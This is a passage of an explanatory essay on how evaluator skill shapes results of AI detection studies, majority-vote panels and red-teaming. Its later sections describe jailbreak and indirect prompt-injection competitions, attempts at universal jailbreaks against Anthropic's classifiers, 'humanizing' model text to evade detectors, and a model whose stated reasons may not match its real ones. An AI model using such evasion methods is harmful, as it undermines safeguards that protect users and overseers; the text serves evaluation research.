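|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary online participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | 42% | 48% |

Without training, the super-recognisers as a group were not reliably better than chance at telling AI faces from real ones. They beat the ordinary participants only because the ordinary participants tended to mistake AI faces for real ones. Training helped both groups by similar amounts, so the super-recognisers' advantage probably does not come from spotting rendering flaws. To get the strongest judges, a tester would need to select people and then train them.

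Individual scores also varied widely within the groups. Untrained super-recognisers averaged 54% on the pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The task used 80 AI faces, and over 80 pairs luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Some super-recognisers must therefore have been right fairly consistently, while others were consistently wrong.

Consistency within one session could still come from a rule that a person happened to adopt that day. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, checked for this by retesting 100 of their 250 ordinary participants a week later. Participants saw 75 pairs of faces, each for about 1.5 seconds. Scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.88 after correction for measurement error.

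Because participants repeated the same test, some of that stability may be specific to those faces. But scores on different parts of the test also agreed well, with an internal consistency of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers designed the test to rank people reliably, keeping pairs on which performance correlated with performance on the rest of the test. They also chose an older generator because faces from newer ones might have left almost everyone near chance, so people who consistently spot the faces in this test may not consistently spot the latest ones.

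Neither experience with AI nor confidence predicted scores. The best predictor was a general ability to tell similar objects apart, ahead of face recognition. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) reports that this ability also predicts how people respond to faces made by ChatGPT-4o. But its raw correlation with scores in the 2025 work was only 0.22, so it would be a poor way to choose individual judges.

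Skill at detecting AI-generated faces may not carry over to other kinds of AI output. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people to judge 40 faces and 40 voices. Performance on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in performance on the other, and the link was not statistically significant.

The title overstates what the data show. People's accuracy on the voices had a standard deviation of about 9 points, and luck alone would produce about 8. The voice test could therefore barely rank people by skill, and its correlation with the face test would have been weak even if both tests measured the same skill. For now, a tester who needs good judges of voices should select them with a voice test.

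### When judges vote

If individual scores are noisy, one alternative is to combine several judges' verdicts. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, will reach the right majority verdict about 94% of the time:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The three terms are the chances that five, four and three judges are right. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) generalises the result. If independent judges are equally accurate and better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises with every two judges added and approaches 100%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) also proves that no other way of combining such judges' votes makes fewer errors if the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

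Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. Gray and colleagues' untrained online participants were right 42% of the time. Five independent judges with that accuracy would be right only 35% of the time by majority vote.

The reliability of a majority verdict also depends on its margin. When five judges with 80% accuracy split 3–2, two votes on each side cancel out, so the verdict is only as reliable as one judge's opinion, which is right 80% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general formula: if each judge is right with probability p and the majority wins by d votes, the majority is right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). For fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6.

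### Shared mistakes

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Many of the Finnish judges, for example, took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human. Suppose that one text in ten fools everybody, and that five judges err independently on the rest while each remains 80% accurate overall. Their majority vote is then right 89% of the time, compared with 94% if all their errors were independent. Even a thousand such judges could not get past 90%, because they would all be wrong about the same tenth of the texts.

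*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews the mathematics of such cases, starting with a 1992 result by Ladha. Strong positive correlation between votes can stop a majority's chance of being right from approaching certainty. Negative correlation helps because the judges' opposite mistakes cancel out. A tester might therefore gain more from adding a judge with a different method than a slightly better judge who uses the same clues as everyone else.

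AI judges seem especially prone to shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. A model made an error when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

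k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was also a majority vote.

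### One expert against a crowd

On a second set of sentences, Kohli's best single model scored 84.2% and the panel of nine scored 77.7%. On a third task, the best model scored 91.2% and the panel 88.7%. Kohli picked the best model using the same items that produced its score, so the winner's curse applies, but with 1,000 items and nine models, luck would add less than 2 points on average. The 6.5-point lead on the second set is too large for luck to explain, while the 2.5-point lead on the third task is less secure.

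Earlier research found that panels of models did better than single judges. Kohli explains the apparent conflict by noting that that research compared panels with the average judge. A panel can beat its average judge without beating its best one, because weaker judges that make the same errors can outvote the strongest.

If judges are independent, whether a panel can match one better judge depends on the skill gap. Five judges with 60% accuracy reach only 68% by majority vote, and matching one judge with 90% accuracy would take about 40 of them. If the tester knows each judge's accuracy p, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One judge at 90% then outweighs five at 60%, but not six. Better weights don't fix shared errors, though. Accuracy weighting and another established method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli's panels lost to correlation, even with access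 to the correct answers.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. AI Impacts reports that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast, and that one of them beat the project's main algorithm in its second year. Combining forecasts helped ordinary forecasters most. A crowd whose members have different weaknesses is a good substitute for an expert when nobody knows who the experts are.

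### How many judges and how many trials?

A claim about the top 1% of people requires a pool that contains some of them. A random sample needs 29 people for a 95% chance of including anyone from the top 10%, and 299 for the same chance of including anyone from the top 1%. If the 36 or 37 judges in the Finnish and New Zealand Turing tests had been random samples of the public, each test would have had about a 30% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. A tester would need a pool of 1,000 to have about ten such people to study.

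The tester also has to recognise skilled evaluators. The table shows the share of apparent top performers who really belong in that group. It uses the earlier shrinkage example, where true accuracy has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 7 points, and assumes a bell curve.

| Trials per judge | Apparent top 10% who belong there | Apparent top 1% who belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 15% |
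| 200 | 68% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 77% |

With 20 trials, most of the judges who score in the top 10% don't belong there. Even 200 trials correctly identify the top 1% only about half the time. Fewer trials would be enough if judges differed more, or if the tester chose the trials as carefully as Chow and colleagues did. By a standard formula, cutting their 75-trial test to 20 trials would lower its consistency from 0.80 to about 0.52, and extending it to 300 would raise it to about 0.94. To find skilled forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein advise starting with thousands of people, asking them 100 or more questions, and picking the top 2%.

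Most testers can't give 1,000 people 200 trials each. They could instead give everyone 20 trials and then give the best 50 another 200, which would cut the number of judgements from 200,000 to 30,000. The second round would give an unbiased estimate of how good those 50 people are. Under the table's assumptions, however, the short first round would discard about six of the ten people who truly belong in the top 1%. This design can therefore show that skilled judges exist, but it will tend to understate how good the very best are.

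A report on the best evaluators should show how the whole pool scored and how many trials each person completed, with a margin of error for any group it singles out. It should also state how many people the researchers screened, what rule they used to select the best, including any exclusions, and whether they fixed that rule before seeing the scores. In Gray and colleagues' untrained single-face task, participants had to pass at least three of five attention checks, which removed 27 of 90 super-recognisers but only 13 of 74 online participants. Their online repository holds each participant's face-test scores, so other researchers can check who qualified as a super-recogniser.

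## How much does detection of AI-written text depend on the reader?

Most people who try to tell AI writing from human writing do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. The best evidence that some readers do far better comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). In that study, five people each read 300 articles, which is enough to measure each reader's skill separately.

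### Five batches of sixty articles

The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write its own version. Each batch mixed 30 human articles with their 30 AI counterparts in random order. Readers did not see the titles or know that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each article human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and explained their choice in a paragraph. They had about a week per batch, and nobody told them which answers were right.

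OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth came from o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. Before the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid their best readers to list the clues they relied on. They then gave o1-pro the list and told it to avoid those clues, a step they call "humanization".

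Five freelancers read the first batch of articles. Four of them had rarely or never used language models, or did not use them for writing. These non-experts caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar habits. Together, these five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 3–4% of the human ones. They also read the other four batches, and their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300.

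### The best reader keeps changing

The first five columns of figures give the share of AI articles that each expert caught in each batch.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | All AI articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
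| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99.3% | 0% |

Expert 4 caught the most AI-written articles, but expert 5 made the fewest mistakes overall and wrongly flagged only 2 of 150 human-written articles. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a pupil would be better off relying on expert 5.

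A tester who picked the top scorer from the first batch would have chosen expert 2, who got 59 of 60 articles right. In the second batch, expert 2 came last, with 45 right. Some regression to the mean was likely, but a fall that large is hard to explain by luck. Russell and colleagues note that expert 2 relied heavily on the words ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because three other experts hadn't used Claude either and caught at least 97% of its articles.

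Expert 3 did worse, catching only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones after a perfect score on the Claude batch. If expert 3 had been the only judge, o1-pro would have passed as human. o1-pro used contractions and slang, which expert 3 took as signs of a human writer. Expert 3 never mentioned formality in explanations for the second and third batches, but mentioned it in 83% of explanations for the fifth.

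The majority vote stayed correct because the other experts rarely missed the same article. In the last batch, expert 3 missed every AI article, so the vote would have failed on any AI article that two of the other four also missed. That never happened, but if their errors had been independent, it would have happened about once in 30 articles on average, so the perfect score on that batch was partly luck.

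### How the researchers found their experts

The experts were a more select group than the paper's title suggests, according to its appendix. The researchers recruited ten people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. All ten took a short test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five people got at least four right and read the rest of the first batch. Four of those five scored 90% or more on the batch and became experts, so six of the ten frequent users didn't qualify. One of the four non-experts used language models daily in a finance job.

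The comparison in the first batch is therefore partly circular, since recruits had to score well on that batch to count as experts. The later batches don't have this problem because selection was over. The average expert still caught 85.5% of the AI articles in those batches and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones, with much of the decline due to expert 3. These readers were plainly skilled at telling the models' articles from human ones.

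The evidence that frequent use makes people good detectors is much weaker. Four of the ten new recruits qualified, compared with none of the four non-experts. If frequent use made no difference, all four people who qualified would still be recruits about 21% of the time. Some good readers may also have failed the five-article test, since someone who gets 80% of such difficult articles right would fail it about a quarter of the time.

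Most of the experts also edited, proofread or wrote for a living, so years of close reading may explain part of their skill. Several non-experts did similar work, which suggests that close reading isn't enough by itself. To find out whether experience with AI creates the skill, researchers would need to give ordinary readers that experience and test them before and after. Five people are also far too few to show how common readers this skilled are.

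### Why wrong readers feel sure

Non-experts often noticed relevant features but misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which is a poor rule for news articles.

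The experts looked for different things. Only expert 1 noticed that the models often reused certain names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Expert 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and expert 5 to whether quotations sounded like real speech. This variety probably helped the majority vote, since articles that lacked one kind of clue still contained others.

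Non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39. One likely reason is that a rule such as "fancy words mean AI" gives a clear answer for almost every article, and readers without feedback never find out that the rule is wrong. People who edit AI text for a living get a kind of feedback every day because they know where the text came from.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to get feedback on their answers either after each pair of texts or only at the end. As the title indicates, people can learn to detect AI text, or at least to recognise when they can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites older work in which training was less successful, raising accuracy against GPT-3, a model from 2020, to only about 55%.

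### Doctors, teachers and lovers of fiction

Knowing the subject seems to help very little. Doru (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, asked 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars to pick the ChatGPT version from pairs of German medical essays. The medical experts were right 72% of the time and the humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers relied mostly on style, especially repetition and poor coherence, and content errors made little difference. Only a fifth of the readers said they had experience with ChatGPT. A careful reader apparently needed little subject knowledge or experience with ChatGPT to tell a GPT-3.5 essay from a human one when shown both.

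Current models are harder to detect. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 research abstracts. Fifteen were the published originals, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 15 more about the same studies. The urologists identified 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written but only 40% of Claude's. They also labelled 38% of the published abstracts as AI-written, so they could barely tell Claude's from the published ones. Some of the published abstracts may have had undisclosed AI help, which would have made the task harder.

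Teachers have to make this judgement more often than other readers, but the available figures for them come second-hand from the detector company Originality.ai, which has an interest in human detection looking unreliable. Its page *The Most Accurate AI Content Detector* reports that trainee teachers caught 45% of AI essays and experienced teachers 38%. But experienced teachers wrongly accused fewer pupils and were slightly better at telling AI essays from human ones.

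Readers did far better in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, where they correctly labelled 154 of 160 specialists' answers and 112 of 160 chatbot answers. The table compares these groups with the readers in the 300-article experiment. The last column gives sensitivity (d′) calculated from each group's overall rates, where zero means chance performance.

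| Readers | Texts | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, first batch | Articles | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Experts, later batches | Articles | 86% | 6% | 2.6 |
| Urologists | Abstracts | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Trainee teachers | Pupils' essays | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |
| Experienced teachers | Pupils' essays | 38% | 27% | 0.3 |
| Readers of retina answers | Answers to questions | 70% | 4% | 2.3 |

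The retina result may reflect the texts as well as the readers. The chatbots in that study were older, including Claude 3, and an answer to a question leaves more room for a recognisable style than a structured abstract does. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* reports that three experienced liver surgeons were right 79% of the time. But ten of the fourteen texts were AI-written, so a surgeon who called everything AI would have scored 71%.

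The urologists agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, which also shows how rare skilled readers can be in a panel. Skilled readers agree with one another because they are mostly right, so four or five of them would have raised agreement noticeably above chance, though one or two could have gone unnoticed. Confidence didn't predict accuracy, so it couldn't be used to identify them.

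Outside the professions, results are similar. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not judge abstracts significantly better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news written by six models from news written by humans. Participants who claimed more expertise judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, but the average participant made only about two judgements. Accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row, which is a reason to spread a long test over several days.

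The closest thing to a follow-up on current models is *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), which shares a researcher, Marzena Karpinska, with the 300-article experiment. Fifteen avid readers compared published translations of novels with versions by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading about 30 pages of each, they picked out the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons. Frequent AI users did no better than the rest. Of the 20 guesses that readers felt very or extremely confident about, 8 were wrong. Popular beliefs about AI, such as the idea that it overuses em-dashes, misled some readers.

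This does not overturn the earlier finding. A translation takes its plot, characters and much of its phrasing from a human author, so it offers fewer clues than an article the model wrote itself. Ferstler and colleagues also gave each reader only two books. Someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the experiment couldn't have identified an expert. Nobody appears to have repeated the original design with screened readers and the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether people like experts 4 and 5 can still catch almost everything.

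### Experience in articles and in conversation

Judges' knowledge of AI and use of chatbots made no consistent difference to their accuracy in live Turing tests. This differs from what Russell and colleagues found, partly because the Turing test studies compared everyone who took part, while Russell and colleagues kept only the frequent users who passed a detection test. An average over all ten recruits would probably have shown a smaller advantage for experience.

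The kind of experience also differed. Someone who often asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a frequent user but never has to study its prose, whereas an editor has to read it line by line and fix what sounds wrong. The finance worker who used models every day but performed like the other non-experts fits this explanation, though that is only one person.

Detection also depends on the text. A 700-word article in a model's usual style contains many more clues than a few short messages, and the most successful Turing test instructions told the model to abandon that style. Expert 3 made much the same mistake with o1-pro's slang as the Finnish judges did with colloquial Finnish. But the other four experts still caught at least 87% of the humanized articles, so instructions to hide the usual clues don't necessarily fool an experienced reader who has enough text.

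Finally, most Turing test judges play so few games that even a strong link between experience and skill would look weak. A live Turing test judged by people with a proven ability to detect AI-written text would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The best readers against the best detectors

Automatic detectors are evaluators too, and in early 2025 only one of those that Russell and colleagues tested matched the experts' vote. A version of the commercial detector Pangram also caught 99.3% of the AI articles, but it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. GPTZero, which did so well on Turing test transcripts, caught only 47% of the humanized articles. GPT-4o caught 7% of them when asked whether they were AI-written.

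General-purpose models have since become excellent detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a simple prompt and about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but its competitors did just as well.

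The choice of model matters as much as the choice of human reader. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 71% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. In May 2026, many people mocked the magazine Granta for asking Claude whether a prize-winning story was AI-written. Desai and colleagues argue that asking Claude would have been reasonable a few months later.

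No one has tested the five experts and the current detectors on the same texts, so we can't tell from their scores which are better at catching AI text. The evidence on false accusations is far stronger for the detectors. The experts' vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.04%. At those limits, if 10,000 pupils each wrote their own essay, the vote could wrongly accuse up to 240 of them and Pangram up to about 4.

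Machines are also cheaper. Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per reading, so a vote of five readers costs about $14 per article. Pangram charges about 38 cents for an average-length document, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs under 3 cents. Human experts used to have the advantage of explaining their verdicts, but frontier models now explain theirs too.

Their explanations still need checking. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used that argument on AI-written prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. But changing the dates rarely changed its verdicts, so the stated reason may not have been the real one.

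Texts with both human and AI contributions remain difficult for models and people to classify. Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose 97% of the time when the ideas also came from AI, but 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas or the original draft. In some of those drafts, only about 2% of the words had changed, so people might reasonably disagree about whether to call them AI-written. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content* used texts with five degrees of AI involvement. Human raters placed only 19% of them correctly, and their ratings were unrelated to those of three detection tools.

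## How much do red-teaming results depend on the attackers?

A red-teamer's success is easier to interpret than a discriminator's correct guess, because luck alone rarely breaks a well-defended system. It is harder to decide whether to divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, tasks or people, because each rate gives a different impression of the same system.

### Two measures of one test

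The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of red-teaming attempts that succeed. An *any-success measure* is the share of tasks on which at least one person succeeded at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, 50 of whom accounted for about 88% of the activity. The most robust model failed in only 0.5% of attempts, which makes it look nearly safe, but it failed at least once on 13 of the 37 tasks, more than a third.

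An any-success measure can only rise as more people join, so a system that 20 people have tested tends to look safer than one that 2,000 have tested. The attack success rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends heavily on when people give up, because someone who fails a thousand times adds a thousand attempts to the total, while someone who succeeds on the first try adds only one.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a free website where people practise breaking protected language models. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, and 1.97% of the attempts succeeded. But users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried, and every challenge was solved by at least one user. The defences' failure rate therefore depends on whether it is calculated from single attempts, each user's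 eventual results, or the results of all users combined.

A single challenge attracted 26% of all attempts, and only 0.03% of those succeeded. Leaving it out would raise the overall attack success rate from 1.97% to about 2.6% without any change in the other challenges or the users' skill. One user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. An average over attempts therefore describes the average attacker poorly.

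### Ten people with ten attempts each

The number of people matters as well as the number of attempts. Suppose ten people make ten attempts each, with an average success rate of 2%. If they are all equally able and their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Now suppose that 2% of people always succeed and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but the ten people succeed only if at least one of them belongs to that 2%. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. More attempts by the same ten people would make no difference.

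The table adds a case between these extremes, in which 10% of people succeed in 20% of their attempts and the rest never succeed. Every cell is for 100 attempts with an average success rate of 2%.

| Pool | All equally able | 10% of people succeed a fifth of the time | 2% of people always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 100 attempts | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 people, 10 attempts each | 87% | 61% | 18% |
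| 100 people, 1 attempt each | 87% | 87% | 87% |

If skill is rare, ten red-teamers' failure to find a weakness is weak evidence that a larger public won't find one. A developer who assumes that everyone is equally able may instead conclude that the ten would probably have found any weakness. Readers can't tell how rare skill is from the total number of attempts or hours, so a red-teaming report also needs to state how many people took part and how their successes were distributed.

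### How unequal are red-teamers?

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with eleven challenges. Of its 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one challenge, and about a third of those (72) solved all eleven. Many others solved very few, and the researchers call the distribution of skill "bimodal".

That description fits the registrants better than the people known to have taken part seriously. The median player among the 217 solved ten of the eleven challenges, so most were bunched near the top. The other peak consists of the 287 registrants who solved nothing, some of whom may never have started. The contest also couldn't show who was best, because 72 people tied for first place.

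The last challenge did separate the players. Of the 123 who solved the other ten, 72 also solved the last one. Only 2 of the remaining 94 did, although half of them never opened it. Players who did well on the other challenges were therefore more likely to solve the last one, as we would expect if players differ in skill, but differences in time and determination would produce the same pattern.

The success rate also depends on which attackers are counted. The 74 people who solved the last challenge were 15% of registrants, 34% of those who had solved anything, and 44% of the active players who opened it.

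On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a challenge. Many of them may have lost interest, since the median user made only 18 attempts. Mulla and colleagues found that people who used programs to send some or all of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who typed everything by hand. People who can write such programs may be more skilled to begin with, and programs also make it easy to keep trying. The researchers classified any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so their comparison can't separate skill from persistence.

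### Invited red-teamers and an open challenge

Anthropic ran one of the largest tests by selected red-teamers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block dangerous scientific information in conversations with Claude. Red-teamers had to get past the filters and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. They were mainly looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all such questions.

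About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. An earlier Claude model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Most invitees said they had experience breaking language models, and some did this full-time, but the group also included beginners. About 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

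Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Across all their reports, the most successful red-teamer got six of the ten answers in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. But red-teamers had little reason to seek that much detail, because Anthropic paid for answers with half as much.

The any-success measure gives a much worse result at that lower standard. Even for the most resistant question, four reports contained an answer with half the detail, so someone got past the filters on each of the ten questions, although no single report did so on all of them. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers contained less usable information than their scores implied. They also set aside one report that seemed to have succeeded on every question, because it depended on a flaw in how Anthropic had deployed the filters. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of the filters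 themselves, but a real attacker could have used the same flaw.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal methods because an untrained person would need reliable help with many steps. If they had a 60% chance of getting full details for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. This argument is weaker if several people can pool methods that work on different questions.

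Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have found no complete success. Four participants cleared all eight in the last two days, one of them (a team of two) with a universal jailbreak.

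The total of 339 equals the number who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out people who didn't pass it. Even in this partly selected group, only four people, about 1%, cleared every level. A random sample of 50 of the 339 would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of those four and a 15% chance of including the participant with the universal jailbreak.

The public demonstration differed from the earlier test in more than who the attackers were. It had different questions and gave quicker feedback, and Anthropic announced its prizes two days after the start. Some of the selected red-teamers might also have succeeded under these conditions, so the results don't show that the public attackers were more capable. The two tests do show that more than 3,000 hours without a universal success did not guarantee the same result over the next few thousand.

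### What ordinary paid workers achieved

OpenAI used less specialised attackers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to keep obeying its highest-priority instructions when other messages conflict with them. They then recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to doctorates, to try to make it fail. Each assignment paired one version of the system with one type of task and usually went to 17 workers, who could revise their attacks after each failed attempt.

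The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 17 workers succeeds. This chance is calculated, not measured, and assumes that the workers are equally able and independent.

| System | Average attempts per worker on a task | Success per attempt | Success per worker on a task | At least one of 17 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | Over 99.9% |
| With extra training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 88% |
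| With extra training and a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 71% |

The three systems rank in the same order on every measure, so an average is enough to show that the training helped. An average is much less informative about whether somebody will break the final system. If a few task types were much easier than the rest, the true figures in the last column would be lower.

The workers who succeeded at an assignment split its bounty, usually $510. Each earned more when fewer succeeded, so workers had a reason to persist with hard assignments and keep their methods private. Guo and colleagues wanted to discourage sharing because it would make individuals look more able than they were.

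These results can't show how much better specialists are than ordinary workers, because Anthropic's red-teamers faced a different system and a different goal. A fair comparison would give both groups the same system, time limit and pay.

### AI attackers and the capability gap

Using AI models as attackers makes it easier to vary attacker ability while keeping everything else the same. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, each with an attacker and a target. The researchers altered the attackers so that these models would not refuse the task. Each attacker used several methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The success rate was the share of requests on which at least one try worked, using whichever method did best.

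The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Scores on social science questions predicted attacking ability better than scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because getting a model to comply is similar to persuading a person.

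To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. The *capability gap* is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their typical trend across targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

When the two models are equally able, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. The researchers then applied the trend to a human red-teamer, whom they assumed would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these predictions:

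| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

If the forecast is right, human attackers' failure to break a system will become weaker evidence that the system is robust, because the attackers may lack the ability to expose its faults. The best evaluators would then increasingly be AI systems, and an old result could stop holding when somebody releases a stronger attacker, even though the target has not changed.

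The forecast for human attackers is much less reliable than the trend for AI attackers because it is not based on any human results. A multiple-choice score is a crude proxy for red-teaming skill, and near the top of the scale a difference of a few points changes the prediction a lot. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one success elsewhere, which their AI attackers did not do. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers used other language models to help them, so a human attacker's ability can increase as those models improve.

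Targets also differed in ways that general ability did not explain. Four early models in Meta's Llama series were far more robust than expected from their scores, possibly because of heavier safety training, and the researchers left them out of the typical trend. In the 2026 competition, which used human attackers, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's ability and its robustness. The model's developer and training seemed to matter more. But the competition included only 13 models, too few to reliably detect a moderate link.

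### Red-teamers who know the harm at first hand

Some pools of attackers differ in life experience instead of technical skill. *Participatory red-teaming* recruits people whom a system's failures could affect, on the theory that they will notice harms that specialists overlook. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people consider these universities inferior to those in Seoul.

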